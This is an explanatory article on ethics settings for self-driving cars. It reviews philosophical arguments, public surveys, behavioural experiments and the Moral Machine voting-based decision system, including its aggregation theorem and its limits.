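Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He thinks cars should have no programmed rule for choosing one life over another.

He assumes that most personal settings would be selfish, and objects that a selfish setting uses other people merely as a means to the passenger's survival. He says a customer can presume that a delivery driver consents to bring a pizza, but not that the driver consents to being run over so that the customer's car avoids a truck. A mandatory setting, he thinks, has the same fault, except that the state is the one using people, and it also takes a moral decision away from them when the stakes are highest. He argues that public approval would not change this, because a majority can be wrong about ethics.

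Bracanović also argues against the mandatory rule on utilitarian grounds. In a familiar thought experiment, a healthy man visits a hospital for tests, and doctors could kill him and use his organs to save five patients. Most utilitarians oppose killing him, partly because people would become afraid of hospitals. Under the mandatory rule, anyone who crossed a street at the wrong moment could die because they were outnumbered. Bracanović expects this to make people afraid of roads, and the fear to be widespread because nearly everyone uses them.

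He considers the reply that ordinary crashes don't cause such terror and that the rule would make them less deadly. He answers that killing hospital visitors could also improve patients' average chances, and people would still be horrified. But the man in the hospital was in no danger until the doctors chose him, so the comparison works well for a car that swerves onto a pavement but much less well for one that must hit somebody already in front of it. Hübner and White's proposed constraint would deal with most of the objection while keeping the mandatory rule.

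Bracanović accepts that the mandatory rule would save the most lives, and he ranks cars without settings second and cars with personal settings last. But he argues that the rule's moral damage outweighs the extra lives saved. His ranking doesn't hold for every kind of crash. The table gives the expected number of deaths in three examples, assuming that a car with no setting is equally likely to hit either group. In the first example either car may decide, as in Gogoll and Müller's model.

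| Who may die | Selfish settings | No settings | Harm-minimising rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person in one car, or two in another | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| One passenger, or two pedestrians | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Two passengers, or one pedestrian | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

Selfish settings lead to more deaths than having no settings only when pedestrians outnumber passengers, and to fewer when passengers outnumber pedestrians. Which of the two deserves second place therefore depends on how common each kind of crash is.

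It is also unclear what it would mean for a car to have no setting. Hübner and White observe that a car will do something in an unavoidable crash, whether or not its designers planned for it. A car that always brakes in a straight line spares whoever is to the side and hits whoever is in front, and engineers can use simulations to find out who that tends to be. Somebody therefore has to choose how the car brakes and steers, knowing roughly who will bear the risk. There may still be a moral difference between a car that compares lives and one that simply brakes, and a German government commission also opposed trading one life against others.

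### Required defaults with limited choice

A strict rule might discourage people from using self-driving cars. Participants in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) said they would be less likely to buy one if the law required it to minimise casualties. This is one reason to consider the hybrid of legally required defaults and limited personal choice. Its supporters draw on research into choice architecture, or how the presentation of options affects what people choose. A default is useful because many people never change it.

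In Gogoll and Müller's model, if the default minimises harm and a share f of people switch to a selfish setting, the expected number of deaths is 1 + f/2. If one person in ten switches, it is 1.05, so the default keeps nine tenths of the benefit of a mandatory rule. But each person who switches reduces their own risk by 1/6. The default therefore depends on people not bothering or not wanting to change it. They may pay more attention to a setting that could save their life than to most other settings.

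A limit on the choice is more reliable. If nobody could set x above 0.6, every crash in the model would end as it does under the mandatory rule, because a car with one occupant would still sacrifice them to save two people. The limit would allow some extra deaths when the groups are larger and nearly equal. With three people in the car and four outside it, a car at x = 0.6 gives its occupants a total of 1.8 and the others 1.6, so it saves the three. Passengers would have more real choice in crashes where the outcome is uncertain. But Johanna would be no better off than under the mandatory rule if she always travelled alone and met cars carrying two.

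The law could be more relaxed about generous settings, since they don't endanger anyone outside the car, but they can endanger fellow passengers. If x is below one third, a car with two occupants will sacrifice both to save one stranger. A sensible rule might let people choose such a setting if they are traveling alone or if everyone in the car agrees.

Software could also find the compromise between passengers and everyone else. In *A genetic approach to the Ethical Knob* (2020), Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues simulated cars that learn where to set the knob by balancing their passengers' ethical preferences against social values. Their method, a genetic algorithm, tests many neural networks, keeps the ones that score best and varies them to produce the next generation. According to Cartabinaria's lecture notes, *Lesson 5_Ethical_Knob*, a car earns a reward if it swerves to reduce the expected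 harm when the average car would go straight, and a penalty if it goes straight when the average car would swerve. These rewards and penalties change the incentives, much as a tax on selfish settings would, so the simulation can't show that cooperation would develop without them. A regulator who wanted the same result on real roads would need a way to reward and penalise real passengers.

Yoo (2023) also prefers incentives to a single rule. His model has two types of automated car with different moral preferences, and he looks for incentives that let both types share the road with people. One aim is to prevent moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the harm. A uniform, well-publicised rule makes cars easier to predict, but people can exploit that predictability. If every car had to spare the larger group, for instance, a group of pedestrians could step into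 the road knowing that a car with one passenger would swerve.

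## Surveys and experiments: what people want from their own car and from other people's

The argument for a mandatory ethics setting assumes that many people would choose selfishly if they could, and one objection to such a setting assumes that people would refuse to buy a car that might sacrifice them. Nobody sells a car with an ethics setting, so researchers have tested both predictions with surveys and games.

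### Six surveys about sacrificing the passenger

The best-known evidence comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, for which Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan ran six online surveys with a total of 1,928 Americans between June and November 2015. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them 25 cents each.

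In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), the median answer was 85 for how cars should behave and 70 for how people thought they really would. Another 451 people judged cases with between 1 and 100 pedestrians. Only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved and was already strong at five.

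People answered differently when asked about buying a car. In a survey of 259 people, some imagined riding with a family member. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which puts the same question to language models, reproduces one version of the scenario. Twenty pedestrians appear in front of the car on a bridge, and it can either hit them or swerve through a barrier into the river, killing both people inside. Participants who imagined a relative on board still rated sacrificing the passengers as more moral than not, averaging about 60 out of 100. But when they rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, the median was 50 for one that would protect its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them.

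In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among different policies, once for how moral each policy was, once for how comfortable they were with other people's cars following it, and once for how likely they were to buy a car that followed it. A car that kills its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for their own. A car that swerves into one pedestrian to save ten scored well on all three. People therefore accepted trading one life for ten as long as they weren't riding in the car whose passenger would be killed.

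The prisoner's dilemma argument for a mandatory setting predicts this pattern. But the last two surveys suggest that the public doesn't want a mandatory setting. When 376 people considered a law requiring such sacrifices, average support was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, though it was higher for software than for human drivers. The final survey asked 393 people how likely they would be to buy a car. The median answer was 59 out of 100 without a casualty-minimising regulation and 21 with one.

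Gogoll and Müller think even selfish people should want one rule for everybody. Their view depends on people not yet knowing where they will be in a crash. Most of these participants evidently didn't share it, perhaps because the surveys asked them to imagine being passengers in a car about to sacrifice them. A passenger in that situation has nothing to gain from the rule.

Later research has found a similar gap. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review, reports a 2023 study by Joo and Kim in which people rated casualty-minimising cars as more ethical and better for society, but their preferences for themselves didn't match these ratings.

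### How a life-saving rule could cost lives

Bonnefon and colleagues worry that a law requiring casualty-minimising cars could kill more people than it saved, because it would delay the adoption of a much safer technology. They cite an estimate that self-driving cars could prevent up to 90 per cent of crashes.

Suppose that a country would have 1,000 road deaths a year with only human drivers and 100 with only self-driving cars, and that a mandatory ethics setting would prevent a tenth of those 100. That is a high estimate, because unavoidable-harm cases are rare. If deaths fall in proportion to the share of self-driving cars, each percentage point of the fleet that switches saves 9 lives a year without the rule and 9.1 with it. The rule therefore increases deaths overall if it deters more than about one buyer in 91. If it delayed the whole transition by a year, about 900 more people would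 die, and the rule would take about 90 years to make up for that by saving 10 lives a year.

These figures are a strong argument against the rule if people would stay away from self-driving cars because of it. But by the same figures, staying away would be a mistake even for a completely selfish buyer. If the rule meant that a self-driving car cut its passenger's risk of death by 88 per cent instead of 90, the passenger would still be far safer than when driving an ordinary car. The danger is that people would react to the thought of their own car sacrificing them in a crash rather than to the overall risk. Bonnefon and colleagues expect such crashes to influence opinion disproportionately because they are so emotionally striking.

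The adoption argument can also justify more than letting each owner choose a personal setting. *All things equal*, an interview study of experts on autonomous vehicles, mentions researchers who think cars should put their occupants first because the extra sales would save more lives overall. If only adoption counts, the best policy is the one that sells the most cars. That policy would protect pedestrians only as far as car buyers cared about them or the cars were safer in general.

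### Offering a choice in the UK and Japan

Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, examined whether a personal ethics setting would avoid the problem. They surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan online. Participants imagined that in ten years a driverless car would cost the same as an ordinary one and be much safer, and rated how likely they were to buy one. They then chose a policy for their own car, which could be to save the occupants, save the pedestrians, save the greater number, or make a random choice. They chose again after imagining a young family member who was often in the car, and again after imagining one who was often on foot. Finally, they rated how likely they were to buy a driverless car if all driverless cars had the same policy.

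| | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Would choose to save the greater number | 46% | 25% |
| Would choose to save the pedestrians | 23% | 57% |
| Would choose to save the occupants | 23% | 16% |
| Would choose to save the occupants, with young family often in the car | 57% | 40% |
| Would choose to save the pedestrians, with young family often on foot | 50% | 74% |
| Likely to buy a driverless car, no policy mentioned | 74% | 82% |
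| Likely to buy under the most popular single policy | 47% (occupants) | 60% (pedestrians) |

When the question did not mention the family, fewer than one in four people chose the selfish policy. This differs from the American results, and in both countries the most popular policy for people's own cars was also the one most of them wanted if all cars had to be the same. Mentioning a child in the car made the selfish policy the majority choice in the UK. Takaguchi and colleagues also cite a 2021 survey in China in which 580 people were willing to pay more for a car that saved its occupants, although they had no clear moral preference between that policy and saving the greater number.

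Willingness to buy fell under each of the three policies. But about 77 per cent of the British participants and 79 per cent of the Japanese were likely to buy under at least one of them, so a personal setting could in principle satisfy all of these people. Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of settings would sell the most cars and therefore probably save the most lives. They use the term "utility paradox" for the underlying problem that requiring every car to save the most lives could save fewer, because fewer people would buy the cars.

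The survey supports this only indirectly, because it had no question about how likely people were to buy a car with a choice of settings. Participants gave the initial ratings of 74 and 82 per cent before reading about unavoidable crashes, so part of the later drop may come from having thought about dying in one. Also, someone who would buy a casualty-minimising car if every car were the same might not buy one if other people could choose selfish settings, and this reaction to other people's choices creates the dilemma.

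Participants also made 36 choices between pairs of cars with different policies and prices. On average, the British participants treated a switch from saving the greater number to saving pedestrians as equivalent to a £10,700 price increase. The Japanese participants treated it as equivalent to a £4,180 discount, so they would pay more for a car that put pedestrians ahead of them.

These sums are too large to reflect judgements about risk alone. If, as in the earlier insurance example, one car in 100,000 each year is in a crash where the setting decides who dies, the chance over ten years is 1 in 10,000. Someone who pays £10,700 to change the outcome would then be valuing that change at £107 million per crash, many times what governments normally spend to prevent a road death. People may have overestimated how common such crashes are, or used the prices to express how strongly they felt about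 the principle.

Takaguchi and colleagues suggest that governments could allow personal settings at first and require cars to save the greater number once most human-driven cars are gone. By then the rule could no longer push many people back to a more dangerous car. But governments would have to take away a choice that owners had grown used to and might feel strongly about.

### Programming a car in advance

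The experiments by Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch, mentioned in the previous section, suggest that people are less selfish when programming a car than when driving one, which matters if they can choose their own setting. According to Carne's *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, the 1,225 volunteers had to choose whether to run the car's air conditioning for their own comfort or leave it off for the sake of the environment.

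Programming the car made people more cooperative, whatever their general attitude to helping others. The effect persisted when participants could reprogram the car during the game, and in an abstract version of the dilemma without cars. In another experiment, participants changed their programs in response to the other players' behavior.

Other games have given similar results. *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People’s Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports four experiments in which people made fairer decisions in bargaining games when a software agent acted for them than when they dealt with others directly. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that groups were more likely to avert a shared loss when members delegated their contributions to software, although the benefit was smaller in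 groups that mixed humans and software.

In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, the same researchers (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) asked people to program their own car to save either five pedestrians or its driver. Most chose the pedestrians, though the answer depended on how great the risk of injury seemed. People may think mainly about what a car should do when they program it, and about what they would be getting when they compare two cars to buy.

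Gogoll and Müller predict a slide into selfishness. De Melo and colleagues' results make it less likely that many people would start out selfish, but they also show that people respond to how others behave, and that response would drive the rest of the slide.

The outcome may therefore depend on how many people start out selfish. Suppose people who prefer an unselfish setting keep it only if at least 60 per cent of all people do the same. In the UK survey, 77 per cent chose something other than saving the occupants when the question didn't mention family, so nobody would switch. When the question mentioned a young relative often being in the car, only 43 per cent did, so everyone would end up with the selfish setting.

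Real owners would seldom find out how other people had set their cars, so they would have to act on their beliefs, which could be too pessimistic. Participants in the delegation experiment wrongly expected the software agents to contribute less than humans. Publishing statistics on the settings people choose might therefore slow the shift toward selfish settings if most were unselfish, but could speed it up if they weren't.

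### Safety distances in ordinary traffic

All the crash surveys so far ask about dramatic choices between lives. Krügel and Uhl looked instead at where a car should drive in ordinary traffic. In December 2021 they showed 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car between two other road users and asked them to position it with a 99-step slider. The overall risk of a collision was very small, but it was lowest in the middle and grew exponentially as the car moved towards either side. Any collision would kill everyone involved. Each participant saw one of 29 situations, which varied in how many people were in the neighbouring cars, whether one neighbour was a cyclist, and whether the self-driving car carried the participant or was empty.

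On average, people moved the car away from the neighbouring car with more passengers, even when this raised their own risk. When they were riding in the car, they moved it about 1.6 steps further away for each extra person in the fuller car. When it was empty, they moved it 2.2 steps per extra person, but the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant. People gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant, though in the simplest comparison this difference could be due to chance.

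Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic when they face a small risk than when they face certain death, so the social dilemma may be milder in everyday driving. They give the example of a burning building, which people are more willing to enter to save a child if they have a chance of getting out alive.

Part of the explanation may be that passengers in the experiment could protect others at very little extra risk to themselves. In an invented example, a car driving midway between two others has a 1 in a million chance of hitting each. Moving away from the fuller car cuts the risk of hitting it to 0.82 in a million and raises the risk of hitting the other to 1.22 in a million. The passenger's own risk rises only from 2.00 to 2.04 in a million, or 2 per cent, because the two changes nearly cancel out near the safest position. If there are five people in the fuller car and one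 in the other, the expected number of deaths, including the passenger's, falls from 8 to about 7.4 per million trips.

It also matters that Krügel and Uhl's German study asked participants where the car should drive, not which car they would pay for. In the American surveys, people endorsed sacrificing themselves when asked what was moral, and the gap appeared only when they were asked what they would buy. Krügel and Uhl propose repeating their experiment with participants who lose money if their car crashes.

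In a follow-up study, 99 of 108 people knew the middle was safest for them, so few had taken the extra risk by mistake. But the original task was harder to understand. According to the preprint by Krügel and Uhl, 4,104 people started the survey, and only the 1,807 who answered two control questions correctly could finish it. The results therefore describe the minority who understood the situation, while a public vote on safety distances would also include everyone else.

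### Leaving the choice to chance

Some people would rather leave the choice of who dies to chance than to the passenger or a rule. In an experiment reported by Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, German students earned an average of €8.70 each in a tedious task. Some of them then had to decide whether one other student or two others would lose their earnings, or let a computer pick between these outcomes with equal probability. When the decision was hypothetical, 35 per cent chose the random draw. When the money was real, 46 per cent did, while 48 per cent chose to take one person's earnings. Only about 50 people in each group made the decision, so the rise could easily be sampling noise, but the draw was clearly popular in both groups.

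The researchers told deciders in advance that they would learn who had lost the money, so nobody could use the random draw to avoid finding out. This ruled out one selfish motive for choosing the draw. The researchers also asked 72 other students to judge how moral each choice was. Half gave the most points to the random draw, and 46 per cent gave the most to taking one person's earnings.

Bodenschatz and colleagues asked 389 Americans about a hypothetical crash in which an empty self-driving car must kill either one bystander or two. Sixty-eight per cent wanted it to kill one, and 31 per cent wanted it to choose at random, even though this would kill an average of 1.5 people instead of 1. Random choice was much less popular in the UK and Japan surveys, where fewer than one in ten picked it for a car of their own. The crash Bodenschatz and colleagues described did not put participants themselves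 in danger. The researchers speculate that people might accept a lottery more readily than guaranteed sacrifice, so it could be a compromise for crashes in which either one passenger or several pedestrians must die.

People may like the draw mainly because it treats everyone alike. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this with choices between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. They point out that many surveys, including the Moral Machine, force people to pick a victim and so can't detect a wish to ignore these differences. Their survey added a third option, which was to choose at random, alternate between the two outcomes, or take no action and stay on course. Most people wanted an impartial rule, and taking no action was more attractive than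 choosing at random.

In each of these cases the car would kill one person either way, so the result doesn't show that people would want a car to stay on course if that killed two people instead of one.

### Polls in the age of robotaxis

Most people still answer these questions with no experience of the technology. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) is based on a survey from February of that year. A survey of 8,567 US adults by the TBD National Center at the University of Texas found that 7 per cent had ridden in one, with men more than twice as likely as women to have done so. In a US poll reported by UPI (2026), 19 per cent said they would want to own or lease a driverless car, the same as in 2018, while 73 per cent preferred a car they drive themselves.

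Briefly's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* summarises a poll in which residents of cities served by Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, were more likely than people elsewhere to accept autonomous vehicles. Familiarity may reassure people, or Waymo may have started in places that were already receptive. LAist reports that even in Los Angeles County, only 9 per cent of people in a 2026 survey felt safe in a robotaxi, but only 12 per cent felt safe using a ride-hailing app and 27 per cent driving themselves, so the low figure doesn't only reflect distrust of robots.

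CoMotion's *Robotaxis' public opinion problem* describes a survey in which 53 per cent of US residents said they would never ride in a self-driving taxi, and 42 per cent would still refuse if assured that it was completely safe. A completely safe car would never have to sacrifice anyone, so no ethics setting could win over that 42 per cent. CoMotion adds that Waymo has had no trouble finding customers in San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin. Those customers accept a policy they can't choose, which is some evidence against the idea that people will insist on a personal setting, though it doesn't show that they would ride in a car they knew might sacrifice them.

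People may also care about who makes the decision, not only what is decided. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reports two experiments, with 254 and 269 participants, in which people preferred to leave crash decisions to a human driver rather than AI. Someone who rejects a mandatory setting in a survey might therefore be objecting to software making the decision at all, and might be just as unhappy with a personal setting.

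*How does the method change what we measure?* compares text surveys with virtual reality and finds that they give broadly similar results for traffic dilemmas. This makes the preferences less likely to be an accident of one format, but people in virtual reality face no real danger either, so the main uncertainty remains. Surveys are good evidence that people value saving more lives and that they make an exception for their own family. They are much weaker evidence of how many people would buy a particular car, since hardly anyone has experienced such a crash and real buyers would also consider price, comfort and everyday safety.

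Surveys also can't determine which answer should count when the same person gives several. A British parent might want cars in general to save the greater number, but choose to protect the occupants when picturing a child in the back seat. Anyone turning public preferences into a shared policy has to decide which way to ask the question.

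## A voting system built on 1.3 million people's answers

The largest collection of public preferences about self-driving cars comes from the Moral Machine, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built to study how people judge cases where harm is unavoidable. Some of those researchers then worked with computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University to turn people's answers into a system that could make those decisions for a car.

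### What the Moral Machine asked

In each scenario, a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the user chooses who should die. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car that can either stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers (a man, a woman and a boy).

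Users answered 13 scenarios per session. Twelve tested six contrasts, twice each: men or women, young or old, fit or overweight, high or low social status, humans or pets, and more lives or fewer. The site also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The remaining scenario was entirely random. Each group had one to five members drawn from 20 types of character, such as a baby, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal or a dog.

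Between June 2016 and December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.6 million choices. For each contrast, the researchers compared how often users spared one kind of character rather than the other, averaging over everything else that varied. The difference for age was 49 percentage points, so in a choice between young and old, users spared the young about three times in four. They also strongly preferred saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers and staying on course over swerving. Of the 20 characters, users spared the baby most often, and they spared the dog more often than the criminal.

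About 493,000 users also gave their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these traits reversed a preference. For instance, both men and women tended to save women, although women did so more.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 of them into three clusters by the strength of their users' preferences. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern users also put less weight on saving humans over pets and more on saving women. The weak preference for saving pedestrians over passengers was about the same in all three clusters.

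Some of these differences correlate with economic and social conditions. Users in countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare people who crossed illegally, and users in more unequal countries more strongly favoured sparing high-status characters. These correlations suggest that the answers reflect real conditions in each society, and that a policy built from the answers would reproduce a society's inequalities.

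### Four steps from answers to a decision

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) wanted a car to be able to choose as society would, even though philosophers disagree about the right principles. They intended the system as a last resort, for when the car can't avoid harm and the law doesn't determine what it should do.

The first step is to collect comparisons between pairs of outcomes, which the Moral Machine had already done. The second is to fit a preference vector for each voter. The system describes every outcome by a list of features, x, such as the number of people of each type. A voter's preference vector, β, has one weight for each feature, and the voter's score for an outcome is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights:

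score of x = β · x = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ... 

People don't always answer consistently, so the model adds random variation to each score. The probability that the voter chooses x over another outcome z is then

P(x over z) = Φ(β · x − β · z)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If x scores 1 point higher, it is 0.84. The software looks for the vector that makes the voter's actual answers most probable, which means maximising the sum of log Φ(β · chosen − β · rejected) over all of that voter's comparisons. For someone who saves the larger group in nine out of ten choices between groups that differ only by one person, the best-fitting weight for a life is 1.28, because Φ(1.28) is 0.9.

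The third step averages the vectors of all N voters:

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + ... + β_N) / N

Here β₁ is the first voter's whole vector. In the fourth step, the car calculates β̄ · x for each outcome it could bring about and chooses the outcome with the highest value. The averaging is done in advance because a car about to crash has no time to evaluate a million models.

Suppose three voters have weights for just two features, the numbers of pedestrians and passengers saved, and a car can save either two pedestrians or one passenger.

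| | Weight per pedestrian | Weight per passenger | Score for saving two pedestrians | Score for saving one passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Carla | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The car saves the pedestrians, since 1.0 is more than 0.7. If it had to choose between one pedestrian and one passenger, the pedestrian's averaged score would be 0.5 and the passenger's would be 0.7, so it would save the passenger.

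### Why the choice of voting rule stops mattering

Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. Fioravanti and colleagues give an example with three options. With 11 voters, four rank them a, b, c; two rank them b, a, c; three rank them b, c, a; and two rank them c, a, b. Option a beats each of the others by six votes to five, but b wins the Borda count. A designer therefore seems to need a reason for choosing one rule over another.

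Noothigattu and colleagues avoid this with a theorem about voting rules that have three properties. An anonymous rule treats all voters alike. A neutral rule treats all options alike, so swapping two options on every ballot swaps them in the result. Under a monotonic rule, moving a winning option up on some ballots can't make it lose or make a losing option win. Most familiar rules have all three properties, as do the Borda count and plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins. According to the theorem, if the ballots come from the averaged model, the option with the highest average score wins under every such rule, possibly tied with others.

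The proof compares two options, a and b, where a has the higher average score. In the averaged model, the random variation is equally large for every option, so any ranking that places a above b is at least as probable as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. Now suppose that some rule picks b and rejects a, and exchange a and b on the surplus ballots that favour a. If there are only two options and 60 per cent of ballots favour a, for example, this changes 20 per cent of all ballots, so that 60 per cent favour b. These changes move b up and a down, so under a monotonic rule b still wins and a still loses. But the new ballots are the old ones with the names exchanged, so under a neutral rule a must now win. This is a contradiction, so no rule that is both monotonic and neutral can pick b and reject a.

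The proof is sound, but it uses the ballots of one imaginary person, created by averaging all the original voters. This person's scores vary randomly around fixed averages. Those averages place every option on a single scale, which rules out a majority cycle. Averaging therefore removes any cycle among the real voters before a voting rule is applied.

For example, suppose a car has three possible manoeuvres, each of which saves six people. Dan cares only about pedestrians and gives each one a weight of 1.2. Eva cares only about passengers and gives each one a weight of 1, and Farid does the same for cyclists.

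| | Pedestrians saved | Passengers saved | Cyclists saved | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.20 |
| Swerve left | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.13 |
| Swerve right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.07 |

Dan and Farid prefer braking to swerving left, Dan and Eva prefer swerving left to swerving right, and Eva and Farid prefer swerving right to braking. Majority voting on each pair therefore produces no overall winner, because every option loses to another. The averaged model ranks braking first, as does every rule the theorem covers, although two of the three voters would rather swerve right. Braking wins because Dan's weight is slightly larger. If Farid had the weight of 1.2 instead of Dan, the car would swerve right.

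The theorem therefore makes the averaging method a more important choice than the voting rule. Fioravanti and colleagues extend the result to models whose random variation follows other common distributions, and to weaker definitions of what makes one option better than another.

When options are scored on a single scale and the scores are averaged, removing a losing option never changes the winner. This is a practical advantage for a car, whose options change from moment to moment. The Borda count lacks this property. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example of two voters, one of whom ranks five options x, u, v, y, w and the other y, w, x, u, v. Option x wins the Borda count, but if u and v become impossible, y wins, even though neither u nor v would have been chosen. A car using the Borda count might therefore change its decision about braking because a lane it would not have entered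 anyway was blocked.

### What the 98.2 per cent measures

Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a vector of 23 weights for each of 1,303,778 voters, using 18,254,285 comparisons, or about 14 per voter. The weights covered four things: one was for whether the people were passengers or pedestrians, one for whether they were crossing legally, 20 for the types of character, and one for the total number of characters.

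To test the averaged vector, the researchers generated 3,000 decisions and compared its results with those of a simulated vote. They repeatedly picked a voter at random and drew a ranking from that voter's model, then combined the rankings using the Borda count. The averaged vector gave the same winner as the vote 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. Random choices would have matched the vote about 50 and 10 per cent of the time, respectively.

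These figures measure how much the result changes when one average replaces a vote among modelled voters. The two methods can differ, as they do for Ann, Ben and Carla when the car can save either four pedestrians or three passengers. The averaged scores are 2.0 for the pedestrians and 2.1 for the passengers, so the car saves the passengers. In a modelled vote, Ann would choose the pedestrians with a probability of 69 per cent, Ben would almost always choose them and Carla almost never would, so the pedestrians would win with 56 per cent of the vote. The test shows that the average and the vote rarely disagree in the Moral Machine data.

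The 98.2 per cent agreement doesn't show that the models represent the people, because both sides of the comparison use the same fitted vectors. The agreement could be that high even if those vectors were badly wrong. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the actual voters would have chosen as a group. No user of the site faced a choice among ten outcomes.

The individual vectors are open to doubt because 14 answers are too few to determine 23 weights. In the researchers' simulations, where they knew each voter's true vector, 30 comparisons per voter gave the right group decision 84.3 per cent of the time with 10 features but only 74.6 per cent with 20. Very consistent voters cause a further problem. If someone saved the larger group every time, a larger weight for each life would always fit their answers better, so the weight would keep growing until the software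 stopped. With so few answers per person, this will happen often. The size of such a vector then depends partly on a technical setting, yet it determines how much that voter influences the average.

Noothigattu and colleagues reply that better methods exist. Some of the same researchers later predicted people's choices more accurately by assuming that all the voters' vectors come from a common distribution, which allowed them to use information from everyone's answers in each person's model. In a related project for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food, many participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models predicted their choices about 90 per cent of the time. That figure does compare models with real people's answers, and it suggests that the approach can work if participants are willing to answer enough questions.

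More answers wouldn't remove the limits of a weighted sum, however. Someone might think crossing illegally should count against an adult but not a child. A model with one weight for legality and one for each type of character can't represent this view, because it applies the same penalty to both. Noothigattu and colleagues chose simple sums because they are easy to fit for a million people, and accept that richer models would need new methods for fitting and averaging.

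### An unrepresentative and poorly informed electorate

People used the Moral Machine because they happened to hear about it and were curious. Only 27 per cent of those who gave their sex were women, and most users were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Awad and colleagues concede that policymakers shouldn't treat the results as definitive, but they argue that the differences between countries match what other surveys have found, and that the sample probably resembles the people who will adopt self-driving cars first.

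Early adopters are a poor substitute for the public in deciding how a car should treat people outside it. Awad and colleagues also reweighted the American answers to match the US population by age, sex, income and education. This left the direction and order of the preferences unchanged, except in the choice between passengers and pedestrians. The skewed sample may not matter much for most of the Moral Machine's questions, but it does seem to matter for that one.

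Weighting could correct part of the problem. To balance the sexes, for instance, each woman's vector would have to count about 2.6 times as much as each man's. But only about a quarter of the users gave any personal details, and weighting by age or sex cannot correct for an interest in technology. A worldwide average is also biased because it weights each country by how many of its people visited the site. Among the 130 countries in the cluster analysis, the number of participants ranged from 101 to 448,125.

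Users may also have answered carelessly or without understanding the issues. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to cancel out, and it does if the errors are independent. An error of 1 point in each voter's weight then shrinks to about 0.001 in an average over 1.3 million people. But an error that everyone shares doesn't shrink. The Moral Machine told every user that the car knew exactly who would die and what kind of people they were, which no real car knows. If people answer differently about certain outcomes than about risks, as Krügel and Uhl's experiment on safety distances suggests, a larger sample won't remove the resulting bias.

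Hubert Etienne, whose argument the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, objects that users answered on first impression, and that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". Noothigattu and colleagues point to the food charity, where a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees voted. These people knew the subject and thought hard about their answers. This is a persuasive reply for a charity, but the car system was trained on answers from a different kind of voter.

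### Age, sex and status

Another objection is that some features shouldn't affect the decision at all, however people answer. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the Moral Machine's forced choices exaggerate how much people want cars to discriminate. In their survey of 2,352 people in the US and the UK, 87.7 per cent of those who had to choose between men and women saved women. When people could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9 per cent did.

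In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's comment, the Moral Machine researchers pointed out that only the first two options contained the word "kill", which made equal treatment sound better than it was. Bigman and Gray had tried a version that described equal treatment as the car deciding whom to kill without considering personal features. With that wording, 92.6 per cent still supported ignoring sex, but 53.1 per cent now wanted the car to favour people who obeyed the law.

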